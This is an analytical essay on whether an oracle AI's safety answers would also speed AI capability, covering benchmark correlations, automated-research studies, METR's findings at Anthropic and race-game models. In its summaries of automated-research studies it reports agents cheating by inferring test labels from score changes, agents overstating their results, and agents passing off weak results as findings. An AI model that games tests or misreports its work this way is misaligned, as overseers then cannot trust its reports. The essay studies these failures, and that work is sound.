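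These results mainly concern the effect of capability on safety scores, although people sometimes cite them as evidence of entanglement. A high correlation suggests that more capable models score better on a safety test, but it doesn't show that a method designed to improve the safety score would make a model more capable. The negative correlations are more useful to people who want to ask an oracle about safety, because they identify problems that capabilities research won't solve by itself.

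Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of them usable in the main analysis. Models still ranked in much the same order on ethics tests as on capability tests. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and of whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones, measured something other than capability. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

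Desai and colleagues also found that tests of the same safety concept often gave conflicting results, and that how a test was scored could matter more than its subject. This is a problem for any estimate of safety gain, because g is only as meaningful as the safety score used to calculate it. They suggest removing the general-ability component from each benchmark in future work, which would bring the benchmark closer to a comparison at fixed capability.

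The link is weaker in other tests. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions, the correlation between safety and general capability was only about 0.10. This suggests that safety and capability are not the same thing in today's models, but it doesn't show how deliberately improving safety would affect capability.

### AI systems that do safety research

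Experiments in which AI agents do safety research are closer to the oracle case, because an AI supplies the answers and people can measure the effects of those answers.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. The weak model stands in for humans who have to supervise an AI more intelligent than they are. The agents' score was:

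gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true answers − weak teacher)

Each term on the right is accuracy on a task, in this case judging which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Safety and capability are measured here by almost the same number, since the agents succeeded by making the strong model more accurate. Their method makes the model's ability usable when nobody has the true answers, though arguably it adds no new ability, because the model could already have learned the task from true answers.

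When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was only half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also found ways to cheat, such as working out the test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking how their score changed.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose problems that look easier to separate from capability. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For up to 48 hours, each agent read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested each one for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the results with the others. The agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model, which ruled out one easy way to add capability.

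For all ten faults, the top method improved the model's score on a safety test that the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favours the agents because they tried roughly 150 methods for each fault, while the humans got one attempt at each idea.

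Chen and colleagues tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and disqualified a method if any of these scores clearly fell. Because the check did not flag gains, it shows that the winning methods did little damage to these abilities, but not whether they improved them. Half an hour of training to correct a narrow fault seems unlikely to make a model much more capable in general, but a model that invents fewer facts is still a better product.

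The check disqualified several methods, from both agents and humans, because they made the model less capable. This is some evidence against the strong entanglement view, since it shouldn't happen if effective safety research is capability research by definition.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The trial is a small-scale example of using one AI to make its successor safe, but it covered only faults that people already knew how to test for.

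Even if the agents' methods improve only safety, the system that found them could be adapted for capabilities research. It tries ideas, keeps whatever raises a score, and repeats, so engineers could use much the same software if they replaced the safety score with one for training speed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that mistakes in automated safety research may be hard to spot, so researchers could come to believe that a dangerous AI is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

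An oracle built to answer safety questions can also answer capability questions. Only a filter or the operators' own restraint keeps them from using it for capabilities research as well.

People may still be important to the safety half of the work. Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents from a human idea made no difference, whereas *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that humans were still pivotal in coming up with ideas. These findings may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues gave their agents the tests and asked for ways to pass them, while *Aligning Autoresearch* studied the creation of new tests. Deciding what to measure is probably the harder job for safety, and it also adds the least to capability.

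### What would settle the question

A direct experiment would give safety answers to people trying to build more capable models. Researchers could randomly assign engineering teams to receive fifty safety results, fifty ordinary capabilities results, or nothing. Each team would try to train the most capable model it could with the same chips, money and time. Other teams would use the safety results as intended, so that researchers could estimate how much the results improve safety at a fixed level of capability.

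People who believe safety and capability answers are entangled should change their minds if the teams given safety results did no better at capability work than the teams given nothing, and the safety gain held up in larger models and on unfamiliar tests. If the safety results helped nearly as much as the capabilities results, people who believe the answers can be separated should change theirs. The outcome could well differ by type of safety answer, with lie detectors adding almost nothing to capability and training methods adding a lot. That would favour asking an oracle to audit AI systems but not to design successors.

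The experiment would still use a higher safety score as a stand-in for a lower chance of disaster, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces that chance. The experiment also would not show whether a proof of safety leads companies to build something they otherwise wouldn't have. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model, allows for safety work that speeds up capability but has to assume the size of the effect. To measure the effect of a proof, researchers would need records of systems that companies held back for safety reasons and of what the companies did once somebody solved the problem.

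## How much an answer would speed up AI development

The case for refusing to ask AI-design questions is strong only if an answer would save a lot of time. Researchers disagree about how much time it would save because they disagree about what holds AI development back.

Some think laboratories already have more ideas than they can test, so the supply of chips limits how fast they progress. Laboratories would then have to wait for free chips to test an oracle's suggestion, and it might save them a few weeks. Others think good ideas are scarce and laboratories use most of their chips to test bad ones. On that view, one correct answer could save years of searching.

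### What a tenfold saving is worth

Suppose a laboratory is planning a training run of 10²⁷ operations when its oracle describes a method that is ten times as efficient. The same model now needs only 10²⁶. To convert the saving into time, compare it with how fast researchers improve efficiency without an oracle:

months of progress = 12 × log(gain) / log(yearly improvement)

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several estimates of the yearly improvement, and the value of a tenfold gain depends heavily on which one is right:

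| Estimated yearly improvement in efficiency | What a tenfold gain is worth |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 30 months |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 25 months |
| 3.5-fold (whole training process) | 22 months |
| 10-fold (whole training process) | 12 months |

Pretraining is the stage in which a network learns to predict text, before engineers train it further on rewarded tasks. The newest estimate, from February 2026, is 10-fold. By that estimate, the answer is worth about a year of work on training methods.

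That still overstates the laboratory's lead, because developers also keep using more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010. If efficiency triples and computing power quadruples each year, effective compute, the product of the two, grows twelvefold, and the laboratory would have reached the same point without the oracle in about 11 months. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, it would have taken between seven and eight months.

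The saving could determine whether a poorer group can train the model at all. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The original run would cost about $1.4 billion, which a few technology companies and governments could pay. The cheaper run would cost about $140 million, which a national research programme or a start-up could raise in one good funding round.

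The newcomer might save even more than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. At that ratio, a laboratory that trains a model with 10²⁷ operations has used about 10²⁸ in all. Someone with a complete and correct recipe could skip the experiments and use only 10²⁶, a hundredth of that total. But few recipes are that complete, and engineers would want to test one before risking $140 million on it.

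A method can also save less compute on small models than on large ones. One of the studies behind these estimates puts yearly progress in pretraining efficiency at 2.5-fold for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. At those rates, by the time the compute needed to train a very large model has fallen tenfold, the compute needed for a small one has fallen less than threefold. A group that wanted only a modest model would therefore get much less from the oracle's answer than one that wanted to copy the leading developers.

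### When research speeds up research

An answer can also affect the discoveries that come after it. Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^φ

A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. If φ is 0.5, doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by about 1.4. Because A is now twice as high, its percentage growth rate falls by about 29 per cent. Studies of farming, semiconductors and other industries have generally found values of φ well below 1, so these industries have needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady.

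AI adds a second route. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. To measure the strength of each step, Cunningham and colleagues use an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. The total effect of efficiency on its own improvement is:

E = φ + (elasticity of improvement to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency)

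If E is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when nobody adds people or chips. If E is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and if E is below 1, progress slows down unless those inputs grow.

E also determines how long the benefit of a single answer lasts. Suppose efficiency would have tripled every year without the oracle, and the answer multiplies it by ten today. If the laboratory's people and chips grow just as they would have done otherwise, the model gives these leads over where it would have been:

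| Value of E | At once | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 3.0-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.9 | 10-fold | 6.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 1.0 | 10-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |

When E is 0.5, a lead of 25 months shrinks to about 12 months after two years and 5 months after four. It shrinks because the oracle has revealed discoveries that researchers would have made anyway, and the remaining ones are harder. If E is above 1, the lead widens, so the advantage could be permanent. Fading would matter less to operators who can keep asking, because they would get another jump with each answer.

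To estimate whether progress sustains itself today, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per point of capability) × (points gained from efficiency) > 1

They set the first factor at 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the third factor, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model gains about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold. Progress would therefore sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

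The best available estimate is that engineers become about 9 per cent more productive for each point the models gain. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit, so the average gain is 4^(1/16), or about 1.09 times per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answer is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, so the result doesn't rule out self-sustaining progress in the near future.

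A tenfold answer would raise a model's abilities by about 15 points on the same index, nearly the whole gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model.

Two of the people who wrote the paper work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Their July note, METR (2026), calls the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the paper's model. An oracle's answers would affect AI development through this link.

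### If experiments are the limit

The same model can account for the argument that chips limit how fast AI improves. If researchers lack the computing power to test what a more capable AI suggests, extra capability speeds up improvement less, and E falls. A laboratory's progress might accelerate at first and then slow down even if nothing has gone wrong with its AI.

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the way researchers spend their time. Let s be the share of a project that goes into finding ideas, and suppose the oracle makes that part k times faster:

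speedup = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Even if an oracle made the thinking instant, a project that now spends a quarter of its time on thinking and the rest on experiments would go only 1.33 times as fast. A project that now spends three quarters of its time on thinking would go four times as fast.

An oracle could reduce the number of experiments researchers need to run. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements have together made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that two of the most active contributors told METR they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. If failed ideas take up 80 per cent of the time spent on a project, somebody who knew in advance which ideas would succeed could finish in a fifth of the time. An oracle that rated its operators' candidate methods would save them this time.

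How much an answer would speed up AI development would depend on what the oracle already knew. A confined oracle has only the results of experiments that people have already run. If those results don't show whether a method will work in a much larger model, an honest oracle will put the chance of success at something like 55 per cent, and somebody will still have to run the experiment. This is probably a serious limit for new architectures, whose behaviour at full scale is hard to infer from small trials, and a minor one for adjustments to familiar methods.

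Some answers are also worth less than they appear because they improve only part of the process. If two steps each account for half the cost of training and the oracle makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls to 55 per cent of what it was, a 1.8-fold reduction. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that some parts can improve only so much. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

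Nobody has established how far better ideas can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. It is also unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If small ones remain informative, an answer that makes training ten times more efficient lets a laboratory run ten times as many experiments on the same chips, which eases the limit that chips place on research. In their July note, the two METR researchers reviewed the possible limits (data, several kinds of computing power, and progress confined to AI research itself) and didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

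### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of AI speeding up AI development comes from inside Anthropic, and it applies to an oracle only by analogy. In August 2026, METR began examining how much AI was helping Anthropic build better models. Anthropic had invited the researchers, who accept no payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

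Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's researchers estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the project for just over eleven weeks.

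The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate is sensitive to the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the result fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is a measurement error.

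METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It is easy to misread this as 80 per cent of all progress. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9:

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

That leaves 0.18 for everything else. On this reading, the added help from AI accounts for about 38 per cent of Anthropic's current progress (0.72 out of 1.9), which is still a large share.

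The 80 per cent is a judgement, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR (2026) explained why such judgements are difficult in another July note, about measuring AI's research ability. To work out how much of a gain is due to AI, researchers must also estimate what people and computing power contributed, and they can see the gain only once a finished model has it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR ruled out, with some confidence, faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. But METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

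Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected much less, a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks the change is hidden if one looks only at public models, because Anthropic's unreleased models are needed to tell a steady acceleration from a single jump.

The findings are some evidence against the view that chips determine the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's research sped up without a matching surge in training compute, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the findings don't show that progress has become self-sustaining, since Anthropic could still have been adding people and chips for experiments. They also concern tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve rapidly at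 optimising algorithms and much more slowly at less tidy work. An agent would need to be good at that less tidy work to run a company.

### When AI has to supply the idea

METR studied people and AI working together. Two other groups left the AI to do the research alone, and it did badly.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI, called InnovationEval. Epoch AI chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then gave the underlying problem to AI models that had never seen the invention and let them run experiments costing thousands of dollars in chip time. The score was the share of the human method's improvement that a model's own method achieved:

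score = (gain from the AI's method) / (gain from the human method)

Apart from two newer models, the best result was 15 per cent, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 scored 2 per cent, according to the full report (Owen, 2026). The models' own write-ups overstated their results. The two newer models had been trained on material describing the human method and scored higher, but even they didn't fully solve the problem.

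The test covers only one invention, which may not be typical of AI research even if it is hard to match. But the models had plenty of chip time and still didn't find the idea, so computing power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle in this case.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a broader task. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The graders may have been harsh, because they knew an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred approaches, but the faults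 were obvious.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They also proposed research directions much like the ones the human authors had chosen, so they didn't fail for lack of initial ideas. They tested those ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

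The agents of Wen and colleagues did better than these results would suggest, far outperforming human researchers at training a strong model under a weak supervisor, but they could check a score after every attempt to see whether they were improving. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and today's agents mostly reach the low ones. They can easily make many small improvements where a quick test can identify a better algorithm, but an invention like the one in Epoch AI's test is harder for them to reach.

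### Ideas without labour

The doubling at Anthropic is easier to reconcile with the failures in the other two studies if today's AI contributes mostly labour. People at Anthropic choose the problems, and agents write code, run experiments and report back. A good enough oracle would instead supply the inventions and judgement that the agents lacked in these studies, but it couldn't run experiments.

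Anthropic's history suggests that much of the speedup depends on AI doing the work as well as answering questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a period from 2023 to 2025 when staff used chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the output into their text editors. A chatbot used this way is close to an oracle, since it answers and a person does the rest. The amount of code each engineer contributed stayed flat through 2024. According to Anthropic, it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was contributing eight times as much per day as in 2024.

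This is the best available evidence that answers alone would preserve only a small part of the measured speedup, but it is not very strong. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were much less capable than the later agents, so the comparison can't separate the effects of role and ability. Lines of code also measure labour rather than progress, so an answer that saved a team three months by leading it to abandon a bad idea would reduce the count.

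Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Kwa (2026) calculates from the same figure that coding agents still more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Some evidence also suggests that AI can give useful answers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision 50 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview, a more capable model, did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. An oracle could say in one sentence which experiment to run next. If a laboratory makes hundreds of such choices a year, being right more often could save a lot of chip time, though the comparison doesn't measure how much.

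An oracle that only answers questions could still provide part of the speedup by helping with decisions like these, explaining why a training run failed, and forecasting which methods will work. It could also provide some of the programming help, because it can write a program, but a person would have to run the program, read the error messages and ask another question, as Anthropic's engineers did in the chatbot years.

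Nobody has measured how much of AI's contribution at Anthropic comes from answers rather than labour. If answers provided a tenth of it, removing all the labour would leave the company improving its models at about 1.25 times the old rate, and if they provided half, at about 1.54 times. A tenth seems more likely than a half for the models Anthropic has used so far, because the chatbots had little effect on its output.

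The share could be far higher for a superintelligent oracle. Today's models give advice about as good as a human researcher's or somewhat better, so following it changes the course of research only a little. Current measurements don't capture the effect of an oracle that could identify an invention five years before researchers would otherwise have found it.

The oracle's operators could give its answer to ordinary coding agents instead of doing all the labour by hand. These agents already do competent engineering and mostly lack good ideas and judgement. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues might have produced a much better paper if an oracle had told them which hypothesis was true and which dataset would show it. A laboratory that keeps its oracle strictly confined could therefore still get ideas from the oracle and engineering from the agents, and the combination could be worth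 more than the sum of the two.

But Epoch AI's test suggests that knowing an idea may not be enough. The two models that already knew the human method still didn't get its full benefit. They may have remembered it badly or run out of time, and detailed instructions from an oracle would be easier to follow than a half-remembered paper.

### An experiment to separate them

To find out how much answers contribute, a laboratory could randomly assign its teams to four groups and give every team the same chips and the same problem, such as reducing the cost of training a certain model. One group would get no AI. Another could put questions to a model but would have to write and run all the code itself. A third would have agents that carried out instructions but offered no suggestions. The fourth would have both. After three months, the laboratory would measure how much each group had improved efficiency.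 With invented results, relative to the teams without AI, it might find:

| | No agents | Agents that only follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **No advice** | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| **Advice** | 1.1 | 1.9 |

In this example, advice adds only 0.1 for people who do their own engineering but 0.4 for people with agents. A company that measured only the left-hand column would wrongly conclude that answers hardly matter to laboratories that already use agents.

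It would be hard to stop the agents in the third group from contributing ideas, because writing a program involves many small choices. Automating the labour for every group would reduce this problem. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that takes hundreds of ideas written in ordinary language, turns each into code and runs the experiments in parallel. Researchers could feed it ideas from people, from a model or from both, and any difference in the results would come mainly from the ideas.

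A current model's advice is a poor substitute for a superintelligent oracle's. Epoch AI's method suggests a better one. Researchers could give half of the teams working on a problem a one-page description of an important invention that solves it, which its human inventors haven't yet published. The page would be much like an oracle's answer, since it would be correct and better than anything those teams had thought of. If the other teams took nine months to reach the same result and the teams with the page took two, the page would have saved seven months.

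The experiment should be repeated with a tenth of the chips and with ten times as many, to test the dispute about computing power directly. If progress is limited mainly by chips, the page would save little time for teams with few of them, because they would still have to wait to test it. If progress is limited mainly by ideas, the page might save those teams the most time, because they have the least computing power for trial and error. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar trial that varies labour and computing power, but warn that it would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they could make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. The survey could include a question about how much they would gain from knowing in advance which of their current projects will fail.

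## Whether laboratories would hold back from asking

A laboratory that refused to ask an oracle for help with its research might take a year longer to finish it, with no guarantee that its rivals were refusing too. Operators might accept every argument against asking and still ask, because they expected somebody else to.

### Why pessimists expect somebody to ask

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that a large first-mover advantage would reward developers who cut corners on safety. If the first group to build a superintelligence gains a permanent lead, a careful team that finishes a month late may get nothing for its care. A rule against AI-design questions is especially easy to break, because the operators already have the oracle and only need to type a question.

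Gwern Branwen argued more broadly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete AIs that only give information. An agent works faster and costs less because it doesn't have to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. It can also become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the time. If he is right, a company that keeps to an oracle will fall behind competitors that use agents.

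Ten years later, the first reason looks strong. AI companies sell agents, and Anthropic's engineers got little extra code out of Claude until it could run programs itself. The second reason is more doubtful because choosing a good experiment doesn't require a system with goals. The Scientist AI is meant to rank experiments by how much they would reduce uncertainty, and people would then run them. That would be slower than leaving everything to an agent, but the oracle wouldn't have to be less intelligent.

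People in forum discussions of oracles often add that containing one AI does not contain anyone else's. A laboratory could seal its oracle perfectly, never ask it about AI, and still face an agent that a competitor built.

Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* replies in part that safe agents face the same competition, since an agent that stops to ask permission will lose business to one that doesn't. So competitive pressure is a poor reason to prefer safe agents to oracles, and auditors could at least check his rule that advanced AIs may only display text. But the rule doesn't limit what people ask an oracle, so an auditor would have to pass one that only displayed text, even if the text explained how to train an agent.

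### Ten laboratories deciding separately

Suppose ten laboratories each have an oracle, and each has a 10 per cent chance of asking it how to train AI more cheaply. If they decide independently:

P(at least one asks) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Although each laboratory is fairly restrained, at least one will probably ask an oracle AI how to build more capable AI. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of asking, the chance that at least one asks is about 65 per cent. To lower that to 10 per cent, each laboratory's chance of asking would have to be about 1 per cent. If each laboratory instead has a 10 per cent chance of asking every year, the chance that at least one asks within three years is about 96 per cent.

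The laboratory that asks is also likely to be one that underestimates the danger. Even if all ten laboratories want what is best for everyone, each will misjudge the risk a little, and the most optimistic one decides for the rest. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

Real laboratories don't decide independently, which could make it more or less likely that any of them asks. A rumour that one has asked would push the others to ask, but a law or a shared agreement could hold all of them back. If the ten always made the same choice, the chance that anybody asked would be 10 per cent instead of 65. Halving each laboratory's chance of asking, while they still decided separately, would only reduce it to 40 per cent. A law or agreement that covers every laboratory may therefore achieve more than persuading each of them to be careful.

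### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so adding safety always slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

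The teams also have a level of enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It gains from doing this if:

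s − Δ > s × (1 − e)

The left side is roughly what the runner-up can expect from winning, and the right side is what it can expect from letting the leader win. The leader does best by choosing the highest safety level at which the runner-up has no reason to overtake:

s = Δ / e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

The leader can therefore afford more safety when it has a bigger lead and less when the teams dislike each other more. Extra teams make things worse because the top two are then usually closer together. With μ at 1, the average chance of disaster is:

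| | Two teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Enmity of 0.5** | 42% | 82% |
| **Enmity of 1** | 67% | 91% |

Knowledge of capabilities can be dangerous too. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each does best by choosing a safety level of s = μ / (n × e), capped at 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when they know everything. A team that doesn't know how close the race is can't tell how much safety it would have to give up to win.

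In this model, a team that asks its oracle a risky question trades safety for speed, but the answer also changes the teams' capabilities. If the enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.1 ahead, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader's oracle gives it a better, cheaper training method and its lead grows to 0.4, the chance falls to 20 per cent, because the leader now has room to be careful. If the runner-up gets the method instead, the lead may disappear. If everybody gets it and gains equally, the lead stays the same, although the lower cost may let new teams join.

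In the model, a cautious leader therefore has a reason to ask, provided it can keep the answer secret and spends the extra time on safety. The runner-up has at least as strong a reason. The percentages depend on arbitrary settings, and the model assumes the first team to finish wins everything and each team makes a single choice. Real laboratories can watch one another and change their plans, which could help them cooperate or let them take advantage of a rival's temporary weakness.

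### How sure a laboratory would have to be

Whether a laboratory holds back depends partly on how confident it is that the others will. Suppose two laboratories have the following payoffs, shown for one of them:

| | Rival holds back | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Ask** | 3 | 2 |

If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is the better choice when:

4q > 3q + 2 × (1 − q), so q > 2/3

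A laboratory with these payoffs would prefer that everyone hold back, but it will ask if it is less than about 67 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. With nine independent rivals, any one of which could spoil the arrangement by asking, it would need to be about 96 per cent sure of each. Trustworthy inspections could give it that confidence. If asking alone were worth 5 instead of 3, however, the laboratory would ask whatever it believed about its rivals, and only a penalty could stop it.

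Anthropic has described both situations. In *When AI builds itself* (dated 4 June 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*), Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This fits the payoffs in the table. But Anthropic also called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because a developer that carried on while the others paused could take the lead. A developer that cares more about the lead than about the danger would have the second kind of payoffs, and one such developer would be enough to undermine a pause.

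### Calls to slow down

Laboratories already ask AI for help with building AI as a matter of policy. If they think this is too risky, that hasn't stopped them. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the company said it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. These systems can act as well as answer questions, so they only partly resemble an oracle.

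The laboratories have asked for help in stopping. The June document urged preparation for a coordinated slowdown, and Anthropic promised to research ways for developers to verify that others had slowed down. It also wanted rules for what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, both called for slower development, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Amodei's first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

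In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, an October article for TIME, Perrigo (2026) contrasted these companies' warnings about self-improving AI with their work to build it. The companies may still be sincere, since a company can prefer a joint slowdown and also think that slowing down alone would be pointless. Anthropic argues that if one laboratory paused, someone else would take the lead and little else would change. But a company that had no intention of slowing down could also offer to join a slowdown, knowing that its rivals would probably never meet the conditions. A company would give stronger evidence of sincerity by accepting a disadvantage, such as giving inspectors permanent access to its computers before its rivals did.

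### Holding back a release

A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally. In August 2026, Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called "Model 2", which showed a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks. Its staff still used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company wasn't slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release, so it may not have withheld the model out of caution.

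OpenAI's reason was clearer. Axios reported in August that the company was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Giving up a product launch in a competitive market was real restraint, but it applied only to release, and a company can shelve a product while its own researchers keep using the model.

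Keeping an oracle from the public stops strangers from asking it about AI design, but its operators could still ask, and they would be the people best able to use the answers. Withholding a release could even increase their advantage, because they would have a research tool that nobody else could buy.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

Some companies have set thresholds for how far AI may speed up AI research before they take extra precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets out two ways to reach its threshold. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

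1. AI progress is at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
2. It is plausible that automated research is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.
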